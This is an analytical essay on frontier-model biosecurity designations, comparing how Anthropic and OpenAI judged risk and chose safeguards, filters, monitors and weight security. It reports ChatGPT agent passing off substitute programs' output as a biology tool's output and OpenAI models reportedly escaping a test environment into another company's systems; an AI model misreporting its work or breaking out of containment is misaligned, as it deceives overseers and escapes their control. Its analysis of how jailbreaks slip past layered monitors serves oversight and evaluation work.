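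SecureBio's other findings were mixed. ChatGPT agent performed almost perfectly on a DNA design task. On another task, it failed to run a biological design tool, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. Two virologists who questioned it for about ten hours found it better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and at handling several stages of a project in one request. The product changed during testing, and the system then answered in about 15 seconds instead of working through long searches. Its scores fell below o3's, more because of the state of the software that day than because of the model's ability.

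OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity and biosafety specialists to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to expert level on knowledge questions but was less reliable at carrying out actions. The specialists thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skills and judgment. Some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced user back by months.

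The High threshold is about novices, but the specialists thought ChatGPT agent gave the most help to people already past that stage. They also thought a resourceful and persistent novice would be a real threat. OpenAI had separately identified help to experts as a danger worth guarding against, although the definition of High does not include it. The safeguards may therefore have been justified by a risk that the threshold does not cover.

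### What the novice study measured

OpenAI's study of beginners measured how well they did on written quizzes and did not test the threshold itself. After a pilot with experienced testers, the company had a vendor recruit people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two one-hour quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. One quiz was about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other was about anthrax. Participants could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the other.

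With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on the abrin quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the anthrax quiz. OpenAI had designed the study to detect an effect of *d* = 0.6, which it describes as large. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6, with *p*-values of 0.95 and 0.99, and concluded that ChatGPT agent did not have a large effect on people's ability to answer the questions.

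A *p*-value of 0.95 in this test means that the data provide no evidence of an effect above 0.6, but it doesn't show that the effect is below 0.6. Finding out how large the effect could be requires estimating it, which OpenAI's published confidence intervals make possible.

For the abrin quiz, the 95% interval around the control group's average is 4.3 points either way, with 38 people. The standard deviation of individual scores is therefore about 4.3 × √38 / 1.96, or 13.5 points. The same calculation for the 48 people with ChatGPT agent gives 27.9 points. Pooling the two gives a typical spread of 22.7, so:

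*d* = (50.5 − 44.7) / 22.7 ≈ 0.26

The standard error of this estimate is about 0.22. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.61.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Estimated *d* | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.03 | 0.34 |

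The anthrax result is good evidence against a large effect. The abrin result barely excludes one, if at all. An effect of 0.6 on that quiz would be about 14 points, enough to raise an average score from 45% to 58%. The best estimate is a small benefit, but the data are also compatible with none.

The averages may also hide differences between participants. On the abrin quiz, individual scores were about twice as spread out among people with ChatGPT agent as among those without it. Perhaps some participants got useful answers while others spent their hour getting refusals. The anthrax quiz shows no such difference, so this could be due to chance in who took which quiz. Still, an attacker needs only one good route through the safeguards, so the highest scores would have been more informative than the mean.

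The study's main limitation as evidence about the High threshold is that participants used a version of the product close to the one OpenAI was about to release, with its refusals and filters on. The threshold concerns what the model could do without safeguards, whereas the study measures the risk that remains with them. A very dangerous model with effective safeguards would produce a result near zero, as would a harmless model with none. OpenAI appropriately used the results as part of its case that the safeguards were sufficient. They are not evidence that ChatGPT agent was below High, and they are not comparable to Anthropic's ratio of 2.53, which came from a model with its safeguards removed and people who had two days to use it.

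### GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI gave a different reason for treating GPT-5's thinking model as High. For ChatGPT agent, it had pointed to an improvement over earlier models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the thinking model "remains on the cusp" of the threshold and that OpenAI applied the designation "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

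OpenAI introduced one new biology test, TroubleshootingBench, to keep models from finding the answers online. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changed any that came from publications, and set three questions on each about errors in carrying it out. GPT-5 scored highest, one percentage point above o3. It did not lead on the older tests, where ChatGPT agent stayed first on ProtocolQA and o3 stayed first on a set of questions about the unwritten, hands-on knowledge that experienced scientists pick up.

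SecureBio also ran its tests on GPT-5 and found it similar to o3 almost throughout.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 (thinking) | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

These are the versions with safety training. The helpful-only versions also scored close to each other, with 0.825 for GPT-5 and 0.830 for o3 on a long virology design task. Both models did far better than the human experts on the tests that had an expert score, so neither looks harmless. But the scores give almost no reason to apply the designation to one model and not the other.

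The helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 42.9% on the human-pathogen test, about 11 points below the version with safety training. On one of Anthropic's virus-acquisition tasks, the final models also outperformed the helpful-only ones. These results suggest that removing refusals can sometimes reduce a model's measured ability, though the two versions of GPT-5 that SecureBio tested were about two weeks apart, which may account for some of the gap. A cautious developer should use the higher score, as Anthropic did when it reported the highest result from any version to its executives.

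For GPT-5, OpenAI reused its analysis of how attackers might proceed from ChatGPT agent, along with the same automated monitors, which it did not retest. It also cited the novice study again as evidence that beginners could not gain much by extracting information piece by piece, although no one in that study had used GPT-5. Reusing the result is defensible if the monitors were the main reason beginners gained little, since both products had the same monitors. It is less defensible if the result depended on how ChatGPT agent itself answered questions, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where earlier models would have refused outright.

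### Small steps from a model on the cusp

OpenAI justified the designation of ChatGPT agent by arguing that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that improvements that each look minor would eventually add up to take a model over the threshold. The company therefore chose to act before it could identify which improvement would cross it.

This is a good argument against judging each model only by comparison with the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 100 points of some ability, the current model has 90, and each release adds three. Each gain looks small, but the fourth release crosses the threshold. If testing error is larger than three points, the developer may not notice for several releases. Unless it chooses a stopping point in advance, it will probably choose one too late.

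However, the argument does not show where that point should be. If the earlier models were on the cusp, the reasoning applied to them as well. OpenAI released o3 in April without treating it as High in biology, and first applied that designation to ChatGPT agent. One possible defence of drawing the line between them is that ChatGPT agent could search and act in ways that o3 could not, which SecureBio thought would be particularly useful to an attacker. That defence is weaker for GPT-5, which OpenAI also designated High although it matched o3 on SecureBio's tests.

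Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of having crossed the threshold at 20% for o3 and 25% for ChatGPT agent. If it was comparing expected losses, withholding the safeguards at 20% but applying them at 25% would make sense only if the harm they would prevent were three to four times the loss from applying them needlessly. That ratio is very low for a biological weapon, and with a higher one o3 would have needed the safeguards too.

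The record fits better with safeguards having become easier to apply. OpenAI describes its protections for ChatGPT agent as the product of more than a year's work, and applying them would have been much easier once they were built. Even if the chance that a model had crossed the threshold barely changed between April and August, OpenAI could then justify turning on safeguards for a risk that had not been enough to hold back o3.

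### Evidence or readiness

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger ASL-3 protections to its next frontier model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them working before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice in refining them. The tests on Opus 4 therefore had little chance of changing the decision to launch under ASL-3, though they could still have blocked the release if they had failed to rule out ASL-4.

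The choice of tests was consistent with this. Anthropic concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both new models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It put less effort into establishing whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, which would have required harder and slower studies with human participants. This was an efficient use of testers' time because the answer would not have affected the launch, but it also made an undetermined result more likely.

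The companies may have made the three designations in response to signs of danger, or they may have applied safeguards once these were available and used the uncertainty in the tests as a reason. The first reading is convincing for Opus 4. Its virus-acquisition scores and Deloitte's report would have made it very hard to argue that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so Anthropic's policy would have led to ASL-3 even without the earlier decision.

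The evidence for ChatGPT agent is more modest. The model showed a real improvement on search-heavy work and little change elsewhere, which supports the designation only when combined with OpenAI's view that earlier models were already close to the threshold. For GPT-5, OpenAI itself gave the second reading, writing that it had the safeguards, expected to need them soon and saw an advantage in using them early.

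A developer that finishes its safeguards early and switches them on straight away is behaving better than one that waits for proof of danger. The worry is about cases where a model's danger is just as uncertain but the safeguards are unfinished. If a company's caution depends on evidence, it should sometimes have to hold back a model until its safeguards are finished. None of the three designations required this, because the safeguards were ready each time. The closest to a test was o3, which OpenAI released without the designation and later counted among the models on the cusp.

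## Which safeguards the designations brought in, and who chose them

Anthropic and OpenAI had broadly similar safeguards ready in 2025. Both put automated filters around the model, reviewed conversations for misuse and offered rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic had published criteria in advance and reported its measures against each one. OpenAI published more test results but had committed to less beforehand. Each company's own staff decided that its safeguards were good enough.

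### Anthropic's filters and monitoring

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The policy divides this requirement into seven criteria, and Anthropic matched measures to all of them when it activated the protections.

| Criterion | What Anthropic has to do | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways to misuse the model | Work with biosecurity experts |
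| Defence in depth | Build layers that each catch what others miss | Live filters, later review of conversations, a bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously useful help consistently | Adversarial tests during development and before release, the bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Fix weaknesses before they meaningfully help an attacker | Strengthening the filters within days to weeks |
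| Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable | Later review, the bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Trusted users | Set rules for relaxing safeguards and show that other controls make up for it | Vetting organisations, then exempting them from some filters |
| Third-party environments | Document how the model meets the criteria on partners' platforms | The same filters and access rules, with some technical differences in monitoring |

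The main addition was a set of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. These are language models that check what users send and what Claude writes, and block harmful exchanges as they happen. Anthropic's staff described three kinds of use: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and possibly acceptable but close to the dangerous material. They then generated example conversations of each kind and trained the filters on them. A separate monitoring system reviews conversations afterwards. It can be more accurate because no user is waiting for a reply, but it can't stop a harmful exchange.

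ASL-2 already included some of the other measures, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse and a bounty for universal jailbreaks. For ASL-3, Anthropic ran a new round of the bounty before launch, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet protected by the new filters. That round and other adversarial testing revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes.

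The measures match the criteria less closely than the table suggests. The monitoring criterion requires Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable. In its account of the activation, Anthropic names the monitoring tools but not the evidence, so readers can't tell what finding would lead it to conclude that the safeguards were failing. The red-teaming criterion has no pass mark. Anthropic explains in the policy that a sensible pass mark depends on other things, such as how quickly it can respond to a jailbreak. That is reasonable, since a jailbreak that works for an hour is less dangerous than one that works for a month. But without a pass mark, no particular test result would count as a failure.

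At launch, the filters covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was considering whether to extend the filters to some of the others. It still concluded that its measures made it robust to misuse of the model's "CBRN-related capabilities" in general. For the other three kinds of weapon, that meant relying on the remaining layers, such as refusal training. Starting with biology made sense because the test results were most worrying there. Under the policy, however, staff must act as though the model has crossed the whole threshold, which is not divided by weapon type.

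### Protecting the weights

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The standard excludes about ten groups with state-level resources, as well as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic says it excludes these attackers because its tests for the next threshold should confirm that the model would not meaningfully help them.

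Anthropic says it introduced more than 100 new security controls. For example, company devices block unapproved software, and some code changes need extra reviewers. Employees who want access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

The most experimental control limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that a low limit gives the company time to notice a theft. Copying two terabytes of weights, for instance, would take 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second but more than two days at ten megabytes per second. This protection was unfinished when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult "over time".

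The standard also includes an expectation that roughly 5–10% of employees will work on security. Anthropic narrowly met this, reporting 5.2%, which includes people in "security-adjacent" roles, as the policy allows. At a company of 1,000 people, reclassifying three security staff would bring that share below 5%. Headcount is also weak evidence of how good the security is. Anthropic was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

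### OpenAI's layers and how they tested

For a model with High capability in biology, the Preparedness Framework requires security controls and safeguards against misuse. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Two automated systems check users' messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier identifies content about biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, called the monitor, which determines whether the content is safe to show the user.

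OpenAI published recall and precision figures for each of these systems. Recall is the share of relevant content that a system catches, and precision is the share of the content it flags that is relevant.

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | 87.9% safe answers (77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model) |
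| Refusal training | Adversarial prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe answers (90.5% for o4-mini) |
| Topic classifier | Conversations resembling real use | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

The monitor probably catches a larger share of ordinary misuse than its recall figure suggests, because the hard cases included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. But the figure is still relevant, because a determined attacker would also look for hard cases. OpenAI accepted low precision in return for high recall, and about 35% of what the monitor flagged in this test was content it should have let through.

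By a rough calculation, the classifier and the monitor would together catch about 80.4% of dangerous answers (0.960 × 0.838) and miss 19.6%, if their errors were independent. The model gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the expert testers' prompts, so about 2.4% of such prompts (0.121 × 0.196) would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. An attacker who needed 30 of these answers would need nearly 1,300 attempts, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice and ban the account.

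But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone with a universal jailbreak could get past every layer repeatedly and might need only 30 attempts. OpenAI therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, and the results from people who tried to find them are therefore more informative than the recall figures.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. The institute had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The published results show that OpenAI could fix the attacks it knew about, but not how hard it would have been to find another.

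Other testers had less success. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, none of which got past every layer of safeguards. It thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant than comparable models but warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many it fixed, and only a fix makes the product harder to misuse.

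OpenAI also sent two days of test traffic through its system for banning users. Every active tester ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the company can catch people who make many suspicious requests in a short time. It is weaker evidence that the company can catch someone who spreads requests over weeks or months, which is how long OpenAI expects a real weapons project to take.

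OpenAI left a gap in coverage similar to Anthropic's. In its framework, OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, and it designated ChatGPT agent as High in both. But the classifier detects biological content, the monitor's categories concern biological threats, and OpenAI described no equivalent filter for chemistry.

It wrote even less about security, with one short section listing access controls, stronger infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and several security teams. It did not say whether these met the High security standard, which the framework requires for models with High capability in biology. Elsewhere it wrote that it was implementing "safeguards consistent with High capability models", which may or may not include security.

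Even a clear statement would have been hard to check, because the High standard consists largely of principles, such as giving each employee no more access than their job requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that nobody can evaluate a company's security from principles like these. It called for OpenAI to publish results, such as which attacks skilled testers had attempted without success, and to say which attackers it planned to withstand, as Anthropic does.

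### Changing the standard

A developer can influence which safeguards count by changing the standard, by keeping it broad enough that many measures could meet it, or by judging for itself whether its measures are sufficient. Anthropic changed its standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 also excludes any insider who has access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

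Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. The CBRN-3 threat involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause that. Only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights, so in its view they do not significantly affect the risk.

This argument about how likely a theft is seems reasonable, but it leaves out the consequences. Anthropic can't take back stolen weights the way it can patch a jailbreak, and a thief could pass them on to any number of people. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that its threat analysis is concerned with. The employees Anthropic excluded are also the ones best placed to steal the weights.

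On the other hand, people who need access to do their jobs are very hard to defend against, and Anthropic kept controls that apply to them, such as approval by a second person. The change may therefore have weakened what Anthropic promised more than its actual security. Anthropic did not say whether its controls would have met the March wording. The timing is consistent with Anthropic lowering the standard to match what it had built, but also with it reading its own rules more closely because it was about to apply them for the first time.

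Anthropic made the change openly. Under the policy, the board must approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and the company must publish them before they take effect. The publication requirement lets critics compare the two versions, but it does not stop Anthropic from narrowing a standard shortly before having to meet it.

Both companies have also reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic says it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. Neither company cited a competitor as a reason for reducing the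 safeguards on its 2025 models.

### Leaving the list open

OpenAI's framework contains a long table of possible safeguards against misuse, including refusal training, monitoring, bans and identity checks, which it calls illustrative. For every plausible known route to severe harm, OpenAI has to show at least one of three things: users can't get the dangerous help, OpenAI will catch them in time, or the people with access won't misuse it.

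Anthropic's criteria are more specific, but they also describe results more than methods. In October 2024, the company replaced detailed ASL-3 requirements with broader ones so that it could adapt as its understanding improved. Broader requirements make sense because a fixed list could become outdated within months, and a company could complete every item and still have a product that is easy to jailbreak. The disadvantage is that outsiders can rarely point to a missing safeguard and say the company had promised it.

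Performance targets would solve part of this problem without prescribing the methods. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are already supposed to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI disclosed that the topic classifier needed a recall of at least 95%. It gave no target for the reasoning monitor, so readers can't tell whether the monitor's score of 83.8% was a comfortable pass, a narrow one or a result that OpenAI decided to accept after seeing it. Publishing that target would have given attackers little help, because OpenAI had already published the score.

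The security section is in the same appendix as the illustrative examples, but OpenAI introduces it with "We will require the following practices for High capability models". The practices include regular independent audits, with public summaries of the main findings. A critic could reasonably hold OpenAI to this section, although the company could point out that the appendix's introduction describes its contents as examples.

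### Did OpenAI owe a report on misalignment?

The framework also covers the danger that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might cause severe harm on its own. Under the entry for long-range autonomy in a table of abilities that OpenAI is still researching, the company is to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model "has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories".

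OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, one of its tracked categories. The system could also browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, so a report on what it might do without direction would have been relevant. OpenAI's system card for the release does not mention one.

The simplest argument that OpenAI owed the report is the instruction's use of the words "require" and "any". There are three arguments against this. First, the column heading is "Potential response", which suggests something OpenAI might do. Second, the framework's main table lists misuse safeguards and security controls for High capability in biology, while for cybersecurity it adds safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. If every High model needed a misalignment report, the biology entry would probably mention it too. Third, the instruction applies to a model that "has" High capability,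 and OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent did.

The argument from the word "has" is the weakest. The framework's basic duty to have safeguards before release applies to systems that "reach" High capability, and OpenAI took on that duty even though nobody had established that ChatGPT agent reached it. OpenAI could not consistently treat the model as High for the misuse safeguards and then rely on its uncertainty to avoid the report.

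The other two arguments are better, and together they make it more likely than not that OpenAI had no firm obligation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly finds that the framework's text clearly requires safeguards against misalignment only for High capability in cybersecurity. It adds that this requirement might also depend on whether the model has long-range autonomy, and that OpenAI's wording is confusing. OpenAI could have made the same two arguments if it had proved that ChatGPT agent was High in biology, so they don't depend on the designation being precautionary.

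Writing a report might not have been difficult. One way to satisfy the framework is to show that the model can't carry out the harm autonomously. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent could not complete either of two simulated network attacks without substantial help. OpenAI also had the product prompt users to confirm certain actions, restricted the network access of its code-running tool and switched off its memory feature. These measures were designed mainly to limit mistakes and manipulation by malicious websites, but they would also limit a misaligned model. A short report could have explained whether they were enough, or why OpenAI thought the question did not apply.

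### Who decides that the safeguards are sufficient

At both companies, the people who decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards also decide whether those safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's two executives must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, and must review the safeguards at least once a year. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its leadership can accept any risk that remains.

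OpenAI's term "sufficiently" does not specify how much protection High capability calls for. As AI Lab Watch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, safeguards that sufficiently minimise a risk would by definition be adequate for any level of danger. Anthropic's wording is somewhat better because it describes who must be unable to do what, but its executives still have to decide what counts as "highly unlikely".

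OpenAI's reasoning for ChatGPT agent shows how much judgment this involves. OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release, but considered the risk sufficiently low because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, it might ban people who sought dangerous content, and it expected to learn about publicly discovered jailbreaks and fix them. The last reason does not cover an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. To catch that attacker, OpenAI would have to rely on its own monitoring, which the jailbreak might also evade.

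Both companies can point to real outside involvement in the process. UK AISI and FAR.AI found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI published their main findings, including unflattering ones. Anthropic used outside experts, security auditors and bounty hunters, and it published the full text of its standard alongside its account of the measures. These are substantial checks on whether the safeguards work, but the companies still decided whether the safeguards worked well enough, because the testers reported to them and could not stop a release.

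Teran took a much more favourable view of OpenAI's approach in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Teran praised the company for designating the model as High without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and commissioning extensive outside testing, and recommended these practices to other developers.

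Teran commented on the design of the safeguards soon after the release and left open how well they would perform. Teran asks how robust they are against jailbreaks, how OpenAI will vet researchers who want fewer restrictions, and how quickly it can detect a malicious user. AI Lab Watch raised similar questions about the framework, but Teran was more willing to give OpenAI credit before they were answered. Both positions are defensible, because OpenAI disclosed far more than it had to about how it prevents misuse but far too little about security for outsiders to judge it.

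### How much of this comes from the precautionary label

The developers would have had most of this discretion even if tests had proved that the models were over the threshold. Anthropic could still have amended the rule on insiders, OpenAI could still have chosen from an open list, and the same executives would have decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. The claim that precautionary designation lets developers choose which safeguards count therefore mostly criticizes the frameworks, and critics who want to fix the problem should concentrate on the standards.

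A precautionary designation gives developers some extra discretion over which dangers their safeguards cover. If tests had shown that Claude Opus 4 could help beginners make chemical weapons, filters for biology alone would clearly have been inadequate. Because Anthropic had not determined what the model could do, the company could focus on the danger it considered most serious. The same applies to OpenAI's treatment of chemistry.

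Some of OpenAI's duties also depend on a finding that a model has crossed a threshold. For example, it promises to publish information about its safeguards if a model "is beyond a High threshold", but it never said that ChatGPT agent was. It published the information anyway, though a less forthcoming company could have used the wording to withhold it.

The largest difference would appear if the safeguards turned out to be inadequate. OpenAI can't release a model that it has found to be High until the safeguards are sufficient. But no rule requires a precautionary designation, so its leadership could in principle withdraw one and release the model without sufficient safeguards. There is no sign that OpenAI considered this for ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's policy would not allow the same step unless the company first made the case for ASL-2.

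## Whether a precautionary designation answers an allegation of breach

Critics can accuse a developer of breaking its safety framework in at least four ways, and a precautionary designation fully answers only one of them. They may claim that a model crossed a threshold without the added safeguards, that the safeguards were too weak, that an earlier model had crossed the threshold, or that the developer skipped a duty that begins when a model reaches a given level.

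| Allegation | What a critic must prove without a designation | What a designation changes |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | The model was over the threshold and lacked the safeguards | The safeguards are in place, so the claim fails |
| Inadequate safeguards | The model was over the threshold and the safeguards fell short | Only the shortfall remains to prove |
| An earlier model had crossed | The earlier model was over the threshold and lacked the safeguards | The developer's doubts about the new model count against the old one |
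| A skipped duty | The model had reached the level and the developer did not act | The developer has neither confirmed nor denied that the model reached the level |

### No added safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the standard required for a model that could guide a beginner through every stage of making a biological weapon. A later study proving that the model had this ability would therefore not show a breach.

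A precautionary designation protects the developer less than this suggests, because outsiders had little hope of proving that a model had crossed a biology threshold anyway. A breach is much easier to prove when the limit is a number. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The framework of xAI, which develops the Grok models, ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company could not dispute the score, so it argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

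A designation also protects a developer only from the date it applies. OpenAI requires security controls for a High model during development, so a designation announced at launch does not show whether OpenAI protected the weights well enough in the preceding months.

A designation at one level also does not answer a claim that a model has reached the next. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had been treating one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several critics argued the models had reached Critical. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the critics again had to prove a capability.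 One of them, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition of Critical supported the claim but accepted that its wording left room for dispute. Part of the definition concerns models that can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified.

### Safeguards that fall short

Once a developer has made a precautionary designation, critics of its safeguards no longer have to prove what the model can do. In an invented example, critics have a 20% chance of proving that the model crossed the capability threshold and an independent 50% chance of proving that the safeguards fell short. The designation raises their chance of success from 10% to 50%, because they need to prove only the second claim.

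The evidence is also easier to find, because anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the public product, and companies publish some of their own test results. But critics usually have no pass mark to judge the product against.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold. The framework's safeguards for that level include protection against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without this protection.

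OpenAI replied that it had meant to require the protection only for models that can also work independently over long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. The framework mentions such autonomy in the column that describes the risk, not in the one that lists the safeguards. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought it was clear. Because of the label, the dispute was about the safeguards OpenAI owed rather than the model's capability, so neither side had to establish whether the model was really High in cybersecurity.

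OpenAI may have a defence to such claims that was not available to Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards once staff could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so inadequate safeguards would have broken the policy whatever the model's true ability. OpenAI's duty covers systems that "reach" High, so the company could argue that it owed no safeguards for a model it had never found to be High. That argument would be awkward given its public statements. In *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, OpenAI wrote that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High under a framework that "requires additional safeguards".

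### An earlier model that was just as capable

If a developer can't rule out that its new model is over the threshold, and the previous model did about as well on the same tests, critics can ask how the developer ruled it out for the previous one. OpenAI faces this question in biology over o3, which was about as capable as GPT-5.

A similar question arises in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier coding model, to be below High because it did not carry out attacks consistently enough. The company measures consistency with CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real weaknesses in web applications. By OpenAI's report, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The two models also scored the same on a set of professional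 hacking exercises.

Critics of the earlier release can now cite OpenAI's own uncertainty about a later model with very similar scores on two of the company's three main tests. These scores do not prove that OpenAI drew the line in the wrong place, because it also tests whether models can attack a simulated network from start to finish and considers evidence beyond the three tests.

How much this helps critics depends on the rule the developer was under. Suppose a company estimated a 40% chance that its new model had crossed the threshold, and should have given the same estimate for the previous one. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, that would be enough to show a breach, because the burden of proof was on the company. Under OpenAI's framework, critics would have shown that the company was inconsistent, but a 40% chance does not prove that the earlier model reached the High threshold.

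Developers can fairly reply that critics should judge a release by the evidence available at the time. Tests improve, and a result that looked reassuring may look doubtful a few months later. The reply is weaker if the developer had already predicted that its models would soon cross the threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged the model to be below its High threshold in cybersecurity but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". That forecast gave the company reason to closely examine results where the next model fell just short of the threshold.

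Pressing this allegation too hard could backfire. If critics treat every designation as evidence against the previous model, a developer that missed a threshold crossing has a reason not to admit doubt about the next model. Critics might do more good by asking the developer to extend the new safeguards to the older model while people still use it.

### Duties that begin when a model reaches a level

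Some promises take effect only when a model reaches a threshold. A precautionary designation leaves it unclear whether the model has reached it, which is why it is unclear whether OpenAI had to produce a misalignment report for ChatGPT agent. The argument over Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 depended on the same uncertainty.

According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 with a policy that did not publicly define ASL-4.

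*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, where a reader asked whether Anthropic's "not yet determined" wording meant that the company had not technically broken its promise.

A precautionary designation might answer the allegation if the promise is read literally. The promise fell due when Anthropic reached ASL-3. If that meant having a model with ASL-3 capabilities, nobody had established that Anthropic had one. To prove a breach, a critic would first have to prove that it did, which would be difficult.

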